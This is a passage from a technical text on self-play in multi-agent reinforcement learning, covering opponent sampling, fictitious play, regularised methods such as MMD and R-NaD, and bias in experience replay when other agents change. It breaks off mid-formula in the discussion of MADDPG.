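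Training this league took almost 17,000 chip-days, with each of the 12 learning agents using 32 of Google's specialised AI chips for 44 days. The league grew to nearly 900 players. Later leagues can be much smaller. *FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark built on fighting games, uses four learners for each side of a fight: one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. That is still more than PSRO or fictitious self-play, which use one per side.

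### Two drone experiments with different results

More recent experiments have given conflicting results on whether past copies help. Tang and colleagues trained one drone to chase another. The pursuer tries to keep the evader within 3 metres and inside its field of view, while the evader tries to escape from view. The researchers compared training against the latest opponent, against uniformly sampled past opponents, and against past opponents prioritised by how often the learner failed against them.

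The comparison gave every method the same amount of data per role, 131,072 transitions in each of 30,000 updates, or about 3.9 billion in total. Both sides learn from a game between the latest pursuer and evader, but only one side learns when the other is a frozen copy. The two methods that used past copies therefore needed 4,096 simulated arenas, while latest-copy training needed 2,048.

Latest-copy training produced the best average result for both roles when the three groups of learned opponents were weighted equally, even though it used half as much simulation. But pursuers trained with prioritised sampling did best against evaders from both methods that used past copies, and did better than pursuers trained with uniform sampling against all three groups.

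Tests against simple scripted drones revealed a weakness in training against the latest copy. The table gives the share of time the evader was in view, averaged over two training runs.

| Training opponents | Learned pursuer against scripted evader (higher is better) | Scripted pursuer against learned evader (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Latest copy | 0.849 | 0.123 |
| Past copies, uniform | 0.830 | 0.061 |
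| Past copies, prioritised | 0.869 | 0.053 |

The pursuers' scores differ by less than the variation between runs. But evaders trained against the latest copy were in view about twice as long as the other evaders. The scripted pursuer kept them in view only 4% of the time after 2,000 updates, but 12.3% by the end of training. They had apparently forgotten how to escape a simple, slow pursuer while learning to escape a sophisticated one. With only two runs per method, the size of these differences is uncertain.

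Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a much clearer advantage for past copies. They trained three drones to catch a fourth in a net. The learner faced its latest opponent in half of the episodes and a past one, chosen with the (1 − x)² rule, in the other half.

A win rate is too narrow a definition of x for games like this, because a quick catch shows more skill than a slow one and a drone may crash. Gavin and Bronz scored the pursuers 1 − t/τ for a catch after t of the τ available steps, 0 if a pursuer crashed or the evader escaped, and 1 if the evader crashed. Pursuers therefore practised less against evaders that crashed by themselves, and more against those that escaped or caused pursuers to crash.

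| Evader | Catch rate of pursuers trained against the latest copy | Catch rate of pursuers trained against the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 69.3% | 88.1% |
| Trained against the latest copy | 50.9% | 93.3% |
| Trained against the mixture | 22.5% | 88.4% |

The last row slightly favours the mixture, since the pursuers trained on it had faced earlier versions of the same evader. The middle row is more convincing because it reverses this advantage. The pursuers trained against the latest copy had faced policies from the evader's own line, yet they caught it far less often. Each catch rate comes from 10,000 test episodes, so luck in testing is not a concern, but another training run could give different rates.

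The results most likely disagree because Gavin and Bronz kept the latest opponent in half of the episodes, while the alternatives that Tang and colleagues tested used only frozen copies. AlphaStar's smaller experiment fits this explanation, because adding the current agent to prioritised sampling raised the Elo rating from 1,273 to 1,540. The tasks also differ, so the explanation isn't certain. In Tang and colleagues' tests, however, training only against past copies produced evaders that escaped the scripted pursuer more often, and with prioritised sampling it produced the best pursuers against two of the three groups of learned evaders.

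### Filling more than two seats

In a six-player game with one learner, the training program has to fill the other five seats. It can put the same checkpoint in all five or draw a checkpoint separately for each.

Using a single checkpoint for every opponent seat makes win rates easy to estimate, because each game tests the learner against only one policy. But copies of one policy share the same conventions, as DORA's copies did in seven-player Diplomacy, so the learner may train only against groups that coordinate perfectly. Drawing a checkpoint separately for each seat gives more variety but makes it harder to tell which opponent caused a loss. With ten equally likely checkpoints, separate draws produce five identical opponents in only one game in 10,000. A trainer who expects the learner to face both identical and mixed groups after training should deliberately include both.

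The same choice applies to teammates. OpenAI Five and the net-carrying drones used one network for a whole team, which suits a team that will always play together. In the 3D video game Capture the Flag, the For The Win (FTW) agents drew both teammates and opponents from a population of policies training in parallel, so each agent had to cooperate with several partners.

Prioritised sampling also needs a different score when a game has many players. In a six-player game, equally good players each win a sixth of the time, but the sampling weight x(1 − x) is largest when x is one half. Using the win rate as x would therefore favour opponents much weaker than the learner. Using the share of opponents who finish behind the learner fixes this, because that share averages one half among equal players.

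Frozen opponents also remove a larger share of each game's training data as the number of seats grows. A six-player game produces six players' worth of data if the latest policy controls every seat, but only one if the other five players are frozen. Using five frozen players in every game therefore takes six times as many games to collect the same amount of data, compared with twice as many in a two-player game with one frozen player. If only 20% of games have five frozen players, the average is still five players' worth per game. Letting the learner control several seats in those games raises the average further.

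PSRO faces an even steeper increase, because its payoff table needs an entry for every combination of policies. With k policies and n seats, there are kⁿ entries. If the seats are interchangeable, only the number of copies of each policy matters, which reduces the total to

$$\binom{n+k-1}{n}$$

| Ten policies | Entries if seats differ | Entries if seats are interchangeable |
|---|---|---|
| Two players | 100 | 55 |
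| Six players | 1,000,000 | 5,005 |

At 30 games per entry, the six-player table takes about 150,000 games if seats are interchangeable and 30 million if they are not. An eleventh policy would add 3,003 entries in the first case and 771,561 in the second. Interchangeable seats make the problem manageable for a small pool, but many games don't have them. In poker, for example, a player's position affects when it must bet.

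Even with a complete table, finding a Nash equilibrium for six players can be intractable. Two variants of PSRO replace the Nash equilibrium with something easier to compute. Joint PSRO uses a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium, and α-PSRO uses α-rank, which ranks policies and gives a unique answer in polynomial time. Both variants still use the full table, but prioritised sampling needs only the learner's own results, which are ten numbers if one checkpoint at a time fills all the other seats.

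### When a simple pool is enough

A small pool of opponents can work well when stronger policies reliably beat weaker ones. *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (Fieni, Wüthrich and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to manage fuel, battery power and pit stops in two-car races. It saved a copy of the learner whenever the learner's Elo rating was 10 points above the previous best, with at least 50 episodes between copies. It drew each opponent uniformly from the few highest-rated agents.

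Training took about three hours on one workstation and converged within the first 2,000 of 12,000 episodes. The best agent finished with a rating of 1,970 and beat each of the next three, whose ratings were between 914 and 970. This looks like a clear ranking, so a league would have had little cycling to correct. But Fieni and colleagues did not compare their rule with others, and keeping only the highest-rated copies risks dropping a copy that loses to most opponents but has one effective trick. The learner could then forget how to defend against that trick.

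The table shows what the main choices require in a two-player game with 100 saved copies.

| Method | Win rates to estimate | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Latest copy | None | None, but forgetting is likely |
| Uniform or recent window | None | Storage, and many games against weak copies |
| Prioritised | 100, which change as the learner does | Evaluation games for copies that it rarely chooses |
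| PSRO | 4,950 pairings | A newly trained best response for every policy added |
| League with exploiters | 100 or more for each learner | Several learners training at once |

Storage is rarely the main constraint on using past copies. AlphaStar's network uses 55 million weights during play, so at four bytes per weight, 900 copies take up about 200 gigabytes. Running many different copies at once can limit training more, because copies with different weights cannot share a batch.

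Most projects can sensibly start by playing most games against the latest copy and the rest against old copies sampled uniformly, since this doesn't require win rates. If the learner keeps losing to a few old copies in matches between checkpoints, prioritised sampling gives it more games against them.

Playing against past copies cannot reveal a weakness that none of them learned to exploit. To look for such a weakness, the trainer can freeze the finished agent and train a new opponent only to beat it. If the opponent succeeds with a strategy that is missing from the pool, better sampling of old copies will not help, and the extra compute needed to train exploiters is easier to justify. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) best suits two-player zero-sum games where the goal is low exploitability and training a best response takes hours rather than weeks.

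## Averaging and regularising so that training settles

A trainer can also deal with cycling without managing a pool of opponents, by changing how the learner learns from each game. Averaging methods let the latest policy keep cycling but use the average of all policies so far. Regularising methods penalise a policy for moving far from a reference policy, so that the latest policy itself settles.

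### Why the average settles while the latest policy cycles

The basic averaging method is fictitious play, the rule of responding to an opponent's whole history of moves. Karthikeyan and Pant (2025), in *DiffFP*, write the update as

$$\pi_i^{k+1} = \frac{k}{k+1}\,\pi_i^{k} + \frac{1}{k+1}\,\mathrm{BR}(\pi_{-i}^{k})$$

Here πᵢᵏ is player i's average policy after k rounds, and BR is its best response to the opponent's average. Each new best response moves the average less than the one before, because the nth makes up only 1/n of the average when it is added.

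Suppose a single policy plays both sides of rock-paper-scissors, starts with rock, and breaks ties by choosing the move it did not just play. It plays paper twice, then scissors, rock and paper three times each, and repeats those runs of three. After 300 rounds it has played rock 100 times, paper 101 times and scissors 99 times. An opponent who knows these frequencies can gain only 1/300 of a point per game, but one who knows the next move still wins every time, as with the 300 repeated best responses described earlier.

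In a game with several moves, playing the average means drawing one past policy at random before the game and following it to the end. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) explains how a single policy can produce the same play by weighting each past policy, in each situation, in proportion to how often that policy would get there. For example, suppose one policy bets a certain weak poker hand 90% of the time and another bets it 10% of the time. If the opponent raises after a bet, the first policy's reply should count nine times as much as the second's.

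### Neural fictitious self-play and its two memories

Heinrich and Silver's method, neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), gets these proportions right by sampling from actual games. Each agent has two networks. One estimates action values and supplies an approximate best response, while the other imitates the agent's own past best responses and so approximates its average policy. Training repeats these steps:

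1. Before each game, the agent picks the best-response network with probability 0.1 and the average-policy network otherwise. It uses that network for the whole game.
2. It stores every transition (s, a, r, s′) in an ordinary replay buffer of recent play.
3. If it is using the best-response network, it also adds each situation and chosen action (s, a) to a second memory, called a *reservoir*.
4. It trains the best-response network by Q-learning on batches from the replay buffer.
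5. It trains the average-policy network on batches from the reservoir, making the stored actions more likely.

The best-response network needs recent transitions because it should respond to the opponents' current average policies. The average-policy network needs an even sample of the agent's whole history, which a reservoir provides. Once the reservoir is full, the t-th item overall enters with probability equal to the reservoir's capacity divided by t and replaces a random entry, so every item so far has the same chance of being in the reservoir. Heinrich and Silver used a reservoir of 2 million items for Leduc hold'em, a small poker game. At that size, each item has a 10% chance of being in the reservoir after 20 million items. When they replaced the reservoir with a sliding window of recent actions, training diverged.

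With a mixing parameter of 0.1, each agent plays its best response 10% of the time and its average policy otherwise. Agents must sometimes play best responses to have any to record and average, but if they always did, they would again be learning against each other's latest policies. In a two-player game, both players use their average policies 81% of the time and both use best responses 1% of the time. Raising the parameter to 0.5 made progress stall.

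On Leduc, NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06, while common reinforcement-learning methods diverged. In the much larger game of limit Texas hold'em, it approached the strength of the best programs, which relied on expert knowledge of poker. Karthikeyan and Pant have since applied fictitious play to racing and other games with continuous actions. They generate best responses with a diffusion model, a type of network that can represent several quite different good actions in the same situation.

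### How a penalty turns orbits into convergence

*Magnetic mirror descent* (MMD) makes the latest policy converge, so it needs no average. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, define each update as

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\,[q_t(a)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t)$$

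KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero if they are identical. The first term favours actions with high values q. The second pulls the policy towards a reference policy ρ, the *magnet*, with strength α. The third limits how far one update can move the policy, and a larger step size η allows a larger move. When the actions are discrete, the solution is

$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \propto \big[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q_t(a)}\big]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}$$

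One example is rock-paper-scissors with a magnet that plays each move a third of the time. Both players use the same policy, which starts at 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. Against it, rock scores 0 on average, paper 0.25 and scissors −0.25. With η = 0.5 and no penalty, the update multiplies the probability of paper by e^0.125 and that of scissors by e^−0.125, then rescales all three to add to 1. With a penalty of strength α = 0.5, the update also raises each result to the power 0.8 before rescaling, which makes the probabilities more even.

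| Updates | Rock, paper, scissors without penalty | Best opponent's gain | Rock, paper, scissors with penalty | Best opponent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 50%, 28%, 22% | 0.28 | 46%, 29%, 24% | 0.22 |
| 10 | 16%, 52%, 32% | 0.36 | 31%, 35%, 34% | 0.04 |
| 20 | 45%, 10%, 45% | 0.35 | 34%, 33%, 33% | 0.004 |

Without the penalty, the policy slowly spirals outwards, as in the earlier example with gradient steps. The penalty adds a small inward push to every update, which outweighs the outward drift if the steps are small enough relative to the penalty. Sokota and colleagues proved that for η ≤ α/L², where L is the largest absolute payoff, the KL divergence from the end point shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ηα per update. In the example L is 1, so the factor is at least 1.25.

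Training settles at the equilibrium of the penalised game. With a uniform magnet, this is a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which players choose better actions more often but never exclusively. In rock-paper-scissors, it coincides with the Nash equilibrium because the magnet is already that equilibrium. *NashDreamer* (2026) points out that, in general, a fixed magnet leaves some exploitability however long training lasts.

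Two remedies are to weaken the penalty gradually and to let the magnet follow the policy. Sokota and colleagues tried both on games small enough to store the policy in a table. Both did about as well as or better than counterfactual regret minimisation, the procedure behind Pluribus, though an improved version of that procedure did best. According to *NashDreamer*, there is no known proof that MMD converges with either remedy.

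### DeepNash and the moving reference

*Regularised Nash dynamics* (R-NaD) does have a proof for a moving reference, at least in two-player zero-sum games with a single move. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe three steps:

1. Change the rewards. For each action a, the player who takes it loses α log(π(a)/π_ref(a)), and the opponent gains the same amount, so the game stays zero-sum.
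2. Train on the changed game until the policies stop moving.
3. Make those policies the new references, and start again.

They illustrate this with matching pennies and a penalty strength of 0.2. Both players' reference policies start with almost all their probability on heads. The table gives each player's probability of heads. Perolat and colleagues report the first round, and the other two rounds follow from the same equations.

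| | Player who wants a match | Player who wants a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| After round 1 | 89.6% | 26.3% |
| After round 2 | 47% | 39% |
| After round 3 | 48% | 50% |

The first end point is far from the equilibrium of 50% each because the penalty holds both players near a bad reference. Each new reference is better, so the penalty does less harm.

DeepNash used a neural-network version of this procedure to learn Stratego, a two-player board game in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. DeepNash used no data from human games and no search. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked matches on the Gravon games site, which put it third in the site's rankings.

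### Ordinary policy gradients do well too

PPO has close equivalents of all three terms in MMD's objective. It maximises reward, its clipping limits each update, and its usual bonus for *entropy*, or randomness, acts like a penalty for moving away from a uniform magnet. Yet in their larger experiments, Sokota and colleagues found that MMD reliably became less exploitable with training and PPO did not, though they had tuned the penalty and step size for MMD and left PPO at its default settings.

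Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, suspected that better tuning would close the gap. They wrote software that calculates exploitability exactly for five two-player games: a version of liar's dice, and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Exact calculation had been difficult because the games have 6 million to 27 million distinct situations from a player's point of view.

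For each game and each of seven algorithms, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, training every run for 10 million steps. They then reran the best five settings with ten new seeds each, since the best results in a large search may just be due to luck. The first stage had 5,250 runs and the second had 1,750, which together took more than 345,000 CPU hours.

| Algorithm | Approach | Exploitability compared with the others |
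|---|---|---|
| PPO, PPG and MMD | Policy gradient with an entropy bonus or magnet | Best overall, and roughly equal to one another |
| R-NaD | Moving reference policy | Close to the best in a few cases, usually worse |
| NFSP | Fictitious play | Close to the best in a few cases, usually worse |
| PSRO | Best responses to a mixture of saved policies | Mostly poor, though some runs solved one version of Hex |
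| ESCHER | Counterfactual regret minimisation | Poor in every game |

This is strong evidence that a well-tuned policy-gradient method is a good first choice for such games, but it doesn't show that the alternatives are inferior in general. Four of the five games are similar, and Rudolph and colleagues tested the original NFSP and PSRO, not their many later variants. Ten million steps may also be too few for methods that must solve a full reinforcement-learning problem for each best response. All the algorithms seemed to keep improving after that.

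The starting settings may also have helped the winners. The search for all three policy-gradient methods began from an entropy setting that had worked for MMD and is stronger than usual for a single learner. Sokota is an author of both papers. The comparison therefore supports self-play with substantial regularisation, but gives no reason to expect PPO to work with its usual settings.

These results now have some theoretical support. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves that one policy-gradient method approaches a regularised equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. "Best-iterate" means that at least one policy during training comes close to that equilibrium, though it may not be the last one.

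*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) applies policy-gradient self-play to a real-time strategy game with hidden information. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. A moving average of the network's weights consistently played better than the latest weights. Averaging weights takes far fewer computing resources than computing fictitious play's average, but it blends recent networks' weights rather than their behaviour, and has no comparable guarantee.

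### Ataraxos: a stronger Stratego player for under $8,000

In *Ataraxos*, another Stratego program, the penalty and the step size both start large and shrink during training. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, explain that large steps give rapid progress early on, while the strong penalty keeps them from causing cycles. Later, a weaker penalty distorts the policy less, and smaller steps keep training stable. The program stayed weak if the penalty fell too slowly. If the penalty fell too fast, the policy lost its randomness, stopped improving and often became easy to exploit.

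Ataraxos learns from its current or very recent games, so it needs neither an average policy nor importance weights over whole games. It also trains only on moves that turned out much better or worse than expected. This filtering made each training iteration about 2.5 times as fast and, surprisingly, reduced the number of games it needed.

During a match, Ataraxos guesses the opponent's hidden pieces, plays out its candidate moves and makes one more MMD update for the current decision. This search raised its Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218. Without the penalty that keeps the searched policy close to the trained one, the rating fell to 1,733, because the search exploited quirks of Ataraxos's own network that opponents don't share.

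| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | About 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training examples | 5–10 trillion | About 50 billion |
| Estimated training cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Demonstration games at a Stratego World Championship | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

The cost estimate for DeepNash relies partly on one developer's memory of how long training took. Sokota and colleagues argue that DeepNash's opponents on Gravon were far below the top human level, since most strong players had left the site. They could not arrange a direct match because DeepNash's code no longer runs.

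Before its 2025 demonstration games, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, drawing four and losing one. Niemeijer knew the program's strategy would not change and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* has recordings of all the games. The result is good evidence that people cannot easily exploit Ataraxos, but an opponent trained specifically to beat it would be a harder test.

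It is unclear how much of the improvement over DeepNash comes from the regularisation, because the network, the simulator and the use of search also differ. But performance did change materially when Sokota and colleagues stopped reducing the penalty during training, and also when they held the step size constant or trained on every move.

### Guarantees that need two players and opposite rewards

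The convergence proofs apply to idealised versions of these methods, without the errors of neural networks. In two-player zero-sum games, they guarantee the following:

| Method | What converges | Where it converges to |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | The average policy | A Nash equilibrium |
| R-NaD | The sequence of reference policies | A Nash equilibrium |
| MMD with a fixed magnet | The latest policy | A regularised equilibrium |
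| Liu and colleagues' policy gradient | The best policy found during training | A regularised equilibrium |

Heinrich and Silver note that fictitious play also converges in potential games with any number of players. None of these guarantees covers all general-sum games or all games with three or more players.

In Shapley's version of rock-paper-scissors, a tie pays the same as a loss, and a small penalty may not be enough to make training settle. Suppose both players start near the equilibrium and use MMD with a uniform magnet and very small steps. If their policies differ slightly, the difference rotates through the three moves and grows at rate 1/6 − α, where α is the strength of the penalty, so the players spiral outwards when α is below 1/6. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors the rate is −α, so any penalty moves them towards the equilibrium.

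Regularised self-play can still work well where no guarantee applies. Sokota and colleagues applied the techniques behind Ataraxos to Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players, and to *dou dizhu*, in which one player competes against two, and outperformed the previous best programs in both. The agents in each Hanabi team had trained together, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they would play with unfamiliar partners.

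### Making old samples part of the objective

Most policy-gradient methods that use replay treat an old sample as imperfect evidence about how to improve the current policy, and correct it with an importance weight. *Policy as Data* (Peng, Gordon and Brantley, October 2026) gives old samples a different role. In its method, RDA2C, the next policy depends on the average of all the advantages in the replay buffer, and an old estimate counts as much as a new one:

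$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s) \propto \exp\!\big(Z_t(s,a)/\alpha_t\big)$$

Z is a network that the program trains to predict the stored advantages, and α sets how random the policy is. After each round of play, the program labels the actions it took with their estimated advantages, adds them to the buffer, refits Z and computes the new policy directly from Z. Changing the buffer's contents therefore changes the objective. The buffer holds only a window of recent rounds because very old estimates become unreliable.

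With one way of estimating advantages, RDA2C beat PPO on six of eight simulated robot tasks and eight of twelve Atari games. With another, it matched SAC, a widely used off-policy method. All these tests had a single learner, so it is unclear whether the method helps in self-play.

There is some reason to think it might. Suppose an opponent plays rock in one round and paper in the next. Rock, paper and scissors score 0, 1 and −1 in the first round, and −1, 0 and 1 in the second. The averages are −0.5, 0.5 and 0, the same as the scores against an opponent who mixes rock and paper equally. With the full set of scores from every round, RDA2C's rule would amount to a smoothed form of fictitious play in this game, and the old samples would be the right data for it.

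In most of the tests, however, the program could label only the actions it took. Suppose the agent played rock 90% of the time and paper 10% in the first round, then the reverse in the second. Most of its samples of rock come from games against rock, and most of paper from games against paper. In the buffer, paper's average advantage over rock is then only 0.36, although the true figure against the mixed opponent is 1. The agent has no samples of scissors. In longer games, an old advantage estimate also depends on how both players would have continued, and both may be playing differently by the time the program reuses it.

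## Why stored experience misleads when the other players change

Most learners that use replay need to estimate the value of each action against the other players' current policies. A buffer that filled up while those policies were changing gives a biased estimate of that value. Old samples can be the right data, however, for a learner that aims to respond to the average of its opponents' past policies.

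### A bias that more data cannot fix

Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 if the other player chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. The other player chose A 90% of the time in the older half of the buffer and 10% of the time in the newer half. A network that minimises squared error on random batches learns to predict the average reward, 0.5, but the action's expected reward against the current opponent is only 0.1.

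A bigger buffer with the same mixture would produce nearly the same wrong estimate, because chance typically shifts an average of 10,000 samples by less than 0.01.

The error matters when it changes which action the learner chooses. If a second action always gives a reward of 0.3, the learner should now switch to it, but the first action's average reward in the buffer is still higher. When old samples make up a share f of the buffer, that average is 0.1 + 0.8f. It drops below 0.3 only after new samples fill more than three quarters of the buffer, and by then the other player may have changed again.

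An ordinary transition (s, a, r, s′) leaves out the other player's action, so the learner cannot distinguish a change in the opponent's behavior from bad luck.

### Reweighting by the other players' actions

PPO's importance weight corrects for changes in the learner's own policy. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used the same idea to correct for changes in everyone else's. The learner wants the average payoff under the other player's current policy but has samples from an old one. Multiplying and dividing by the old probability turns one average into the other:

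$$\sum_{a_2} \pi_2^{\text{now}}(a_2 \mid s)\, r(a_1, a_2) = \sum_{a_2} \pi_2^{\text{old}}(a_2 \mid s)\, w(a_2)\, r(a_1, a_2), \qquad w(a_2) = \frac{\pi_2^{\text{now}}(a_2 \mid s)}{\pi_2^{\text{old}}(a_2 \mid s)}$$

The weight w is the probability that the other player would choose its stored action today, divided by the probability it gave that action at the time. In a game with many steps, the learner multiplies each sample's squared error by its weight:

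$$L(\theta) = \sum_j w_j \big(y_j - Q(s_j, a_j; \theta)\big)^2$$

Each sample needs a weight for only one time step, because the target y uses the network's estimate of the return from the next state onward. The learner's action needs no weight, since Q is defined as the value of taking that action.

In the example, an old sample in which the other player chose A gets a weight of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and one in which it chose B gets a weight of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

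| Samples | Share of buffer | Payoff | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older half, other player chose A | 45% | 1 | 0.11 | 5% |
| Older half, other player chose B | 5% | 0 | 9 | 45% |
| Newer half, other player chose A | 5% | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| Newer half, other player chose B | 45% | 0 | 1 | 45% |

Samples with a payoff of 1 now carry 10% of the weight, so the estimate is 0.1, as it should be.

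To weight old transitions, the program has to record the probability of the other player's action with each one, and later compute the probability of that action in the same state under that player's current policy. A trainer who runs every player can do this, but it is impossible with outside opponents whose policies are unknown. Weighting also cannot make up for missing data. If the other player had never chosen B, the buffer would have no samples of B to weight up.

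Even when weighting removes the bias, it makes the estimate noisier. In the older half of the buffer, 10% of the samples carry 90% of the weight. If the payoffs were also noisy, averaging 100 of these old samples would reduce that noise only about as much as averaging 12 fresh ones.

### One ratio for every other player

With several other players, the probability of their joint action is the product of their individual probabilities, so the weight is a product too. If each of 20 other players is now 1.2 times as likely to repeat its stored action, the weight is 1.2²⁰, or about 38. If each is 0.8 times as likely, it is about 0.01.

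Zhao and Li (2026), in *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio*, prove that such a product always averages 1 over the old data, but that its variance grows exponentially with the number of players. Let χₖ² be the variance of player k's own ratio. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\prod_k w_k\Big) = \prod_k (1 + \chi_k^2) - 1$$

Suppose every other player used to choose between two actions with equal probability and now chooses one 60% of the time and the other 40%. For each player, the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one is then 1.2 or 0.8, and the variance of this ratio is 0.04.

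| Other players | Variance of the weight | Median weight | Fresh samples needed to average out noise as well as 1,000 old ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 925 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 0.66 | 456 |
| 100 | 49.5 | 0.13 | 20 |

Each player in this example has changed only a little, but with 100 players most of the old data is nearly worthless. In the earlier example, where the other player switched from mostly A to mostly B, one such player reduces 100 samples to the equivalent of 12, and two such players reduce them to the equivalent of fewer than 2.

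How much the policies change makes a large difference. Zhao and Li tested PPO, which uses its data soon after collecting it, in four cooperative games. They compared a joint weight, which multiplies every player's ratio, with an individual weight, which uses only the player's own. With ordinary settings, each ratio had a variance of only about 0.0006. The two weights performed equally well with up to 160 players, and a gap of 4–8% appeared at 320. With a much higher learning rate and smaller batches, PPO's limits cut off 20–45% of the joint weights in the largest games, but none of the individual weights. On a simulated network of 196 traffic lights, training with the joint weight collapsed even with ordinary settings.

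Zhao and Li recommend using only the player's own ratio. This is sensible for PPO, because they prove that, with suitably adjusted advantages, both weights give the same average update at the policies that collected the data. But the players' policies have changed a lot since the samples in an old buffer were collected, so leaving out the other players' ratios would bring back the bias the weights are meant to remove.

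### The StarCraft experiments of 2017

Foerster and colleagues tested weighting on StarCraft battles of three marines against three and five against five. A separate agent controlled each marine on one side and saw only the area around it. The agents shared a reward for damage done, plus a bonus at the end for their side's remaining health. The game's built-in program controlled the enemy with a fixed policy of always attacking, so all the non-stationarity came from teammates.

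Each agent used independent Q-learning. The share of random actions, ε, fell from 100% to 2% over the first 1,500 of 2,500 training games. Foerster and colleagues tried both a *feed-forward* network, which receives only the current observation, and a *recurrent* network, which also retains information from earlier in the game.

They made three changes to the raw weights:

- They clipped each weight to between 0.01 and 2.
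- With n agents, they raised it to the power 1/(n − 1), which turns the product of the other agents' ratios into their geometric mean. Twenty ratios of 1.2 then give 1.2 instead of 38.
- They divided it by a running average of the weights, so that the overall size of the updates stayed constant.

The first two changes reduce variance by weakening the correction. In the example with A and B, clipping lowers the weight of 9 to 2, and the estimate becomes 0.15. That is still much closer to the true value of 0.1 than the unweighted estimate of 0.5.

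Their other remedy, a *fingerprint*, leaves the old samples at full weight and adds an input that indicates how old they are. A teammate's policy may have many thousands of parameters, far too many to use as an input. But the policies that produced the samples in the buffer all lie along the single path that training took, so the network only needs the position on that path. Foerster and colleagues added two numbers to each observation, the training iteration and ε. In the example, the network could then learn that the action was worth 0.9 early on and is worth 0.1 now. When choosing an action, the agent would enter the current fingerprint and get 0.1.

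| Method | Feed-forward network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | Poor, with a sharp drop late in training | Poor, and declining |
| Plain replay | Better than no replay | Better than no replay |
| Replay with weights | Slightly better than plain replay | No clear gain |
| Replay with fingerprints | Much better than plain replay | No gain with three marines, some gain with five |
| Replay with both | No better than fingerprints alone | No better than fingerprints alone |

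Plain replay beat no replay in every case, even though its data were stale. Without a buffer, the agents' training data became very uniform once they rarely acted at random. Their occasional random moves then led to situations whose values the network had not updated for a long time. The benefit of varied data can therefore outweigh the harm from stale data.

The weights had little effect because they became extreme as ε fell. A late policy almost always takes its preferred action, so it gives a very low probability to most of the actions that teammates took at random early in training. Most weights were no larger than about ε, so few samples had any influence. The formula is also only approximate when agents cannot see the whole state, because teammates then act on observations missing from the learner's record.

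Recurrent networks needed less help because they could often infer a sample's age from the play leading up to it. If teammates have been moving at random, the game probably comes from early in training. Foerster and colleagues checked this by fitting a linear model to predict the exploration rate ε from the network's memory halfway through a game. The predictions were reasonably accurate even when the network had trained without fingerprints.

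These tasks suited fingerprints unusually well because much of the change in the teammates' behaviour came from the planned fall in ε, which was one of the two inputs. Foerster and colleagues also point out that once policies have settled, the network has to learn that many different fingerprints now mean the same thing. If a trainer draws opponents from a pool of old checkpoints, the training iteration no longer identifies the opponent, so the fingerprint would have to include the checkpoint's number as well. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists fingerprints as a remedy and includes the policy version among the possible inputs.

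### A critic that sees every action

The bias in the example disappears if the learner records what the other player did. The action pays 1 when the other player chooses A and 0 when it chooses B, and both facts are equally true in old and new samples. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, built their method, MADDPG, around this observation. If π and π′ are any two sets of policies, then

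$$P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_n, \pi) = P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_n, \pi')$$

Once the actions are known, the policies that produced them have no further effect on the next state.

MADDPG is an *actor-critic* method, in which one network (the actor) is the policy and another (the critic) estimates values. Each player has its own critic, so players can have different or even opposed rewards. Every critic receives the observations and actions of all players. Each actor receives only its own player's observations, so the critics are not needed after training.

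This makes the immediate reward and the next state in an old sample safe to reuse. But the critic must also estimate what happens after that, and its target for player i is

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(x', a_1', \dots, a_n'), \qquad a_k' = \mu_k(o_k')$$

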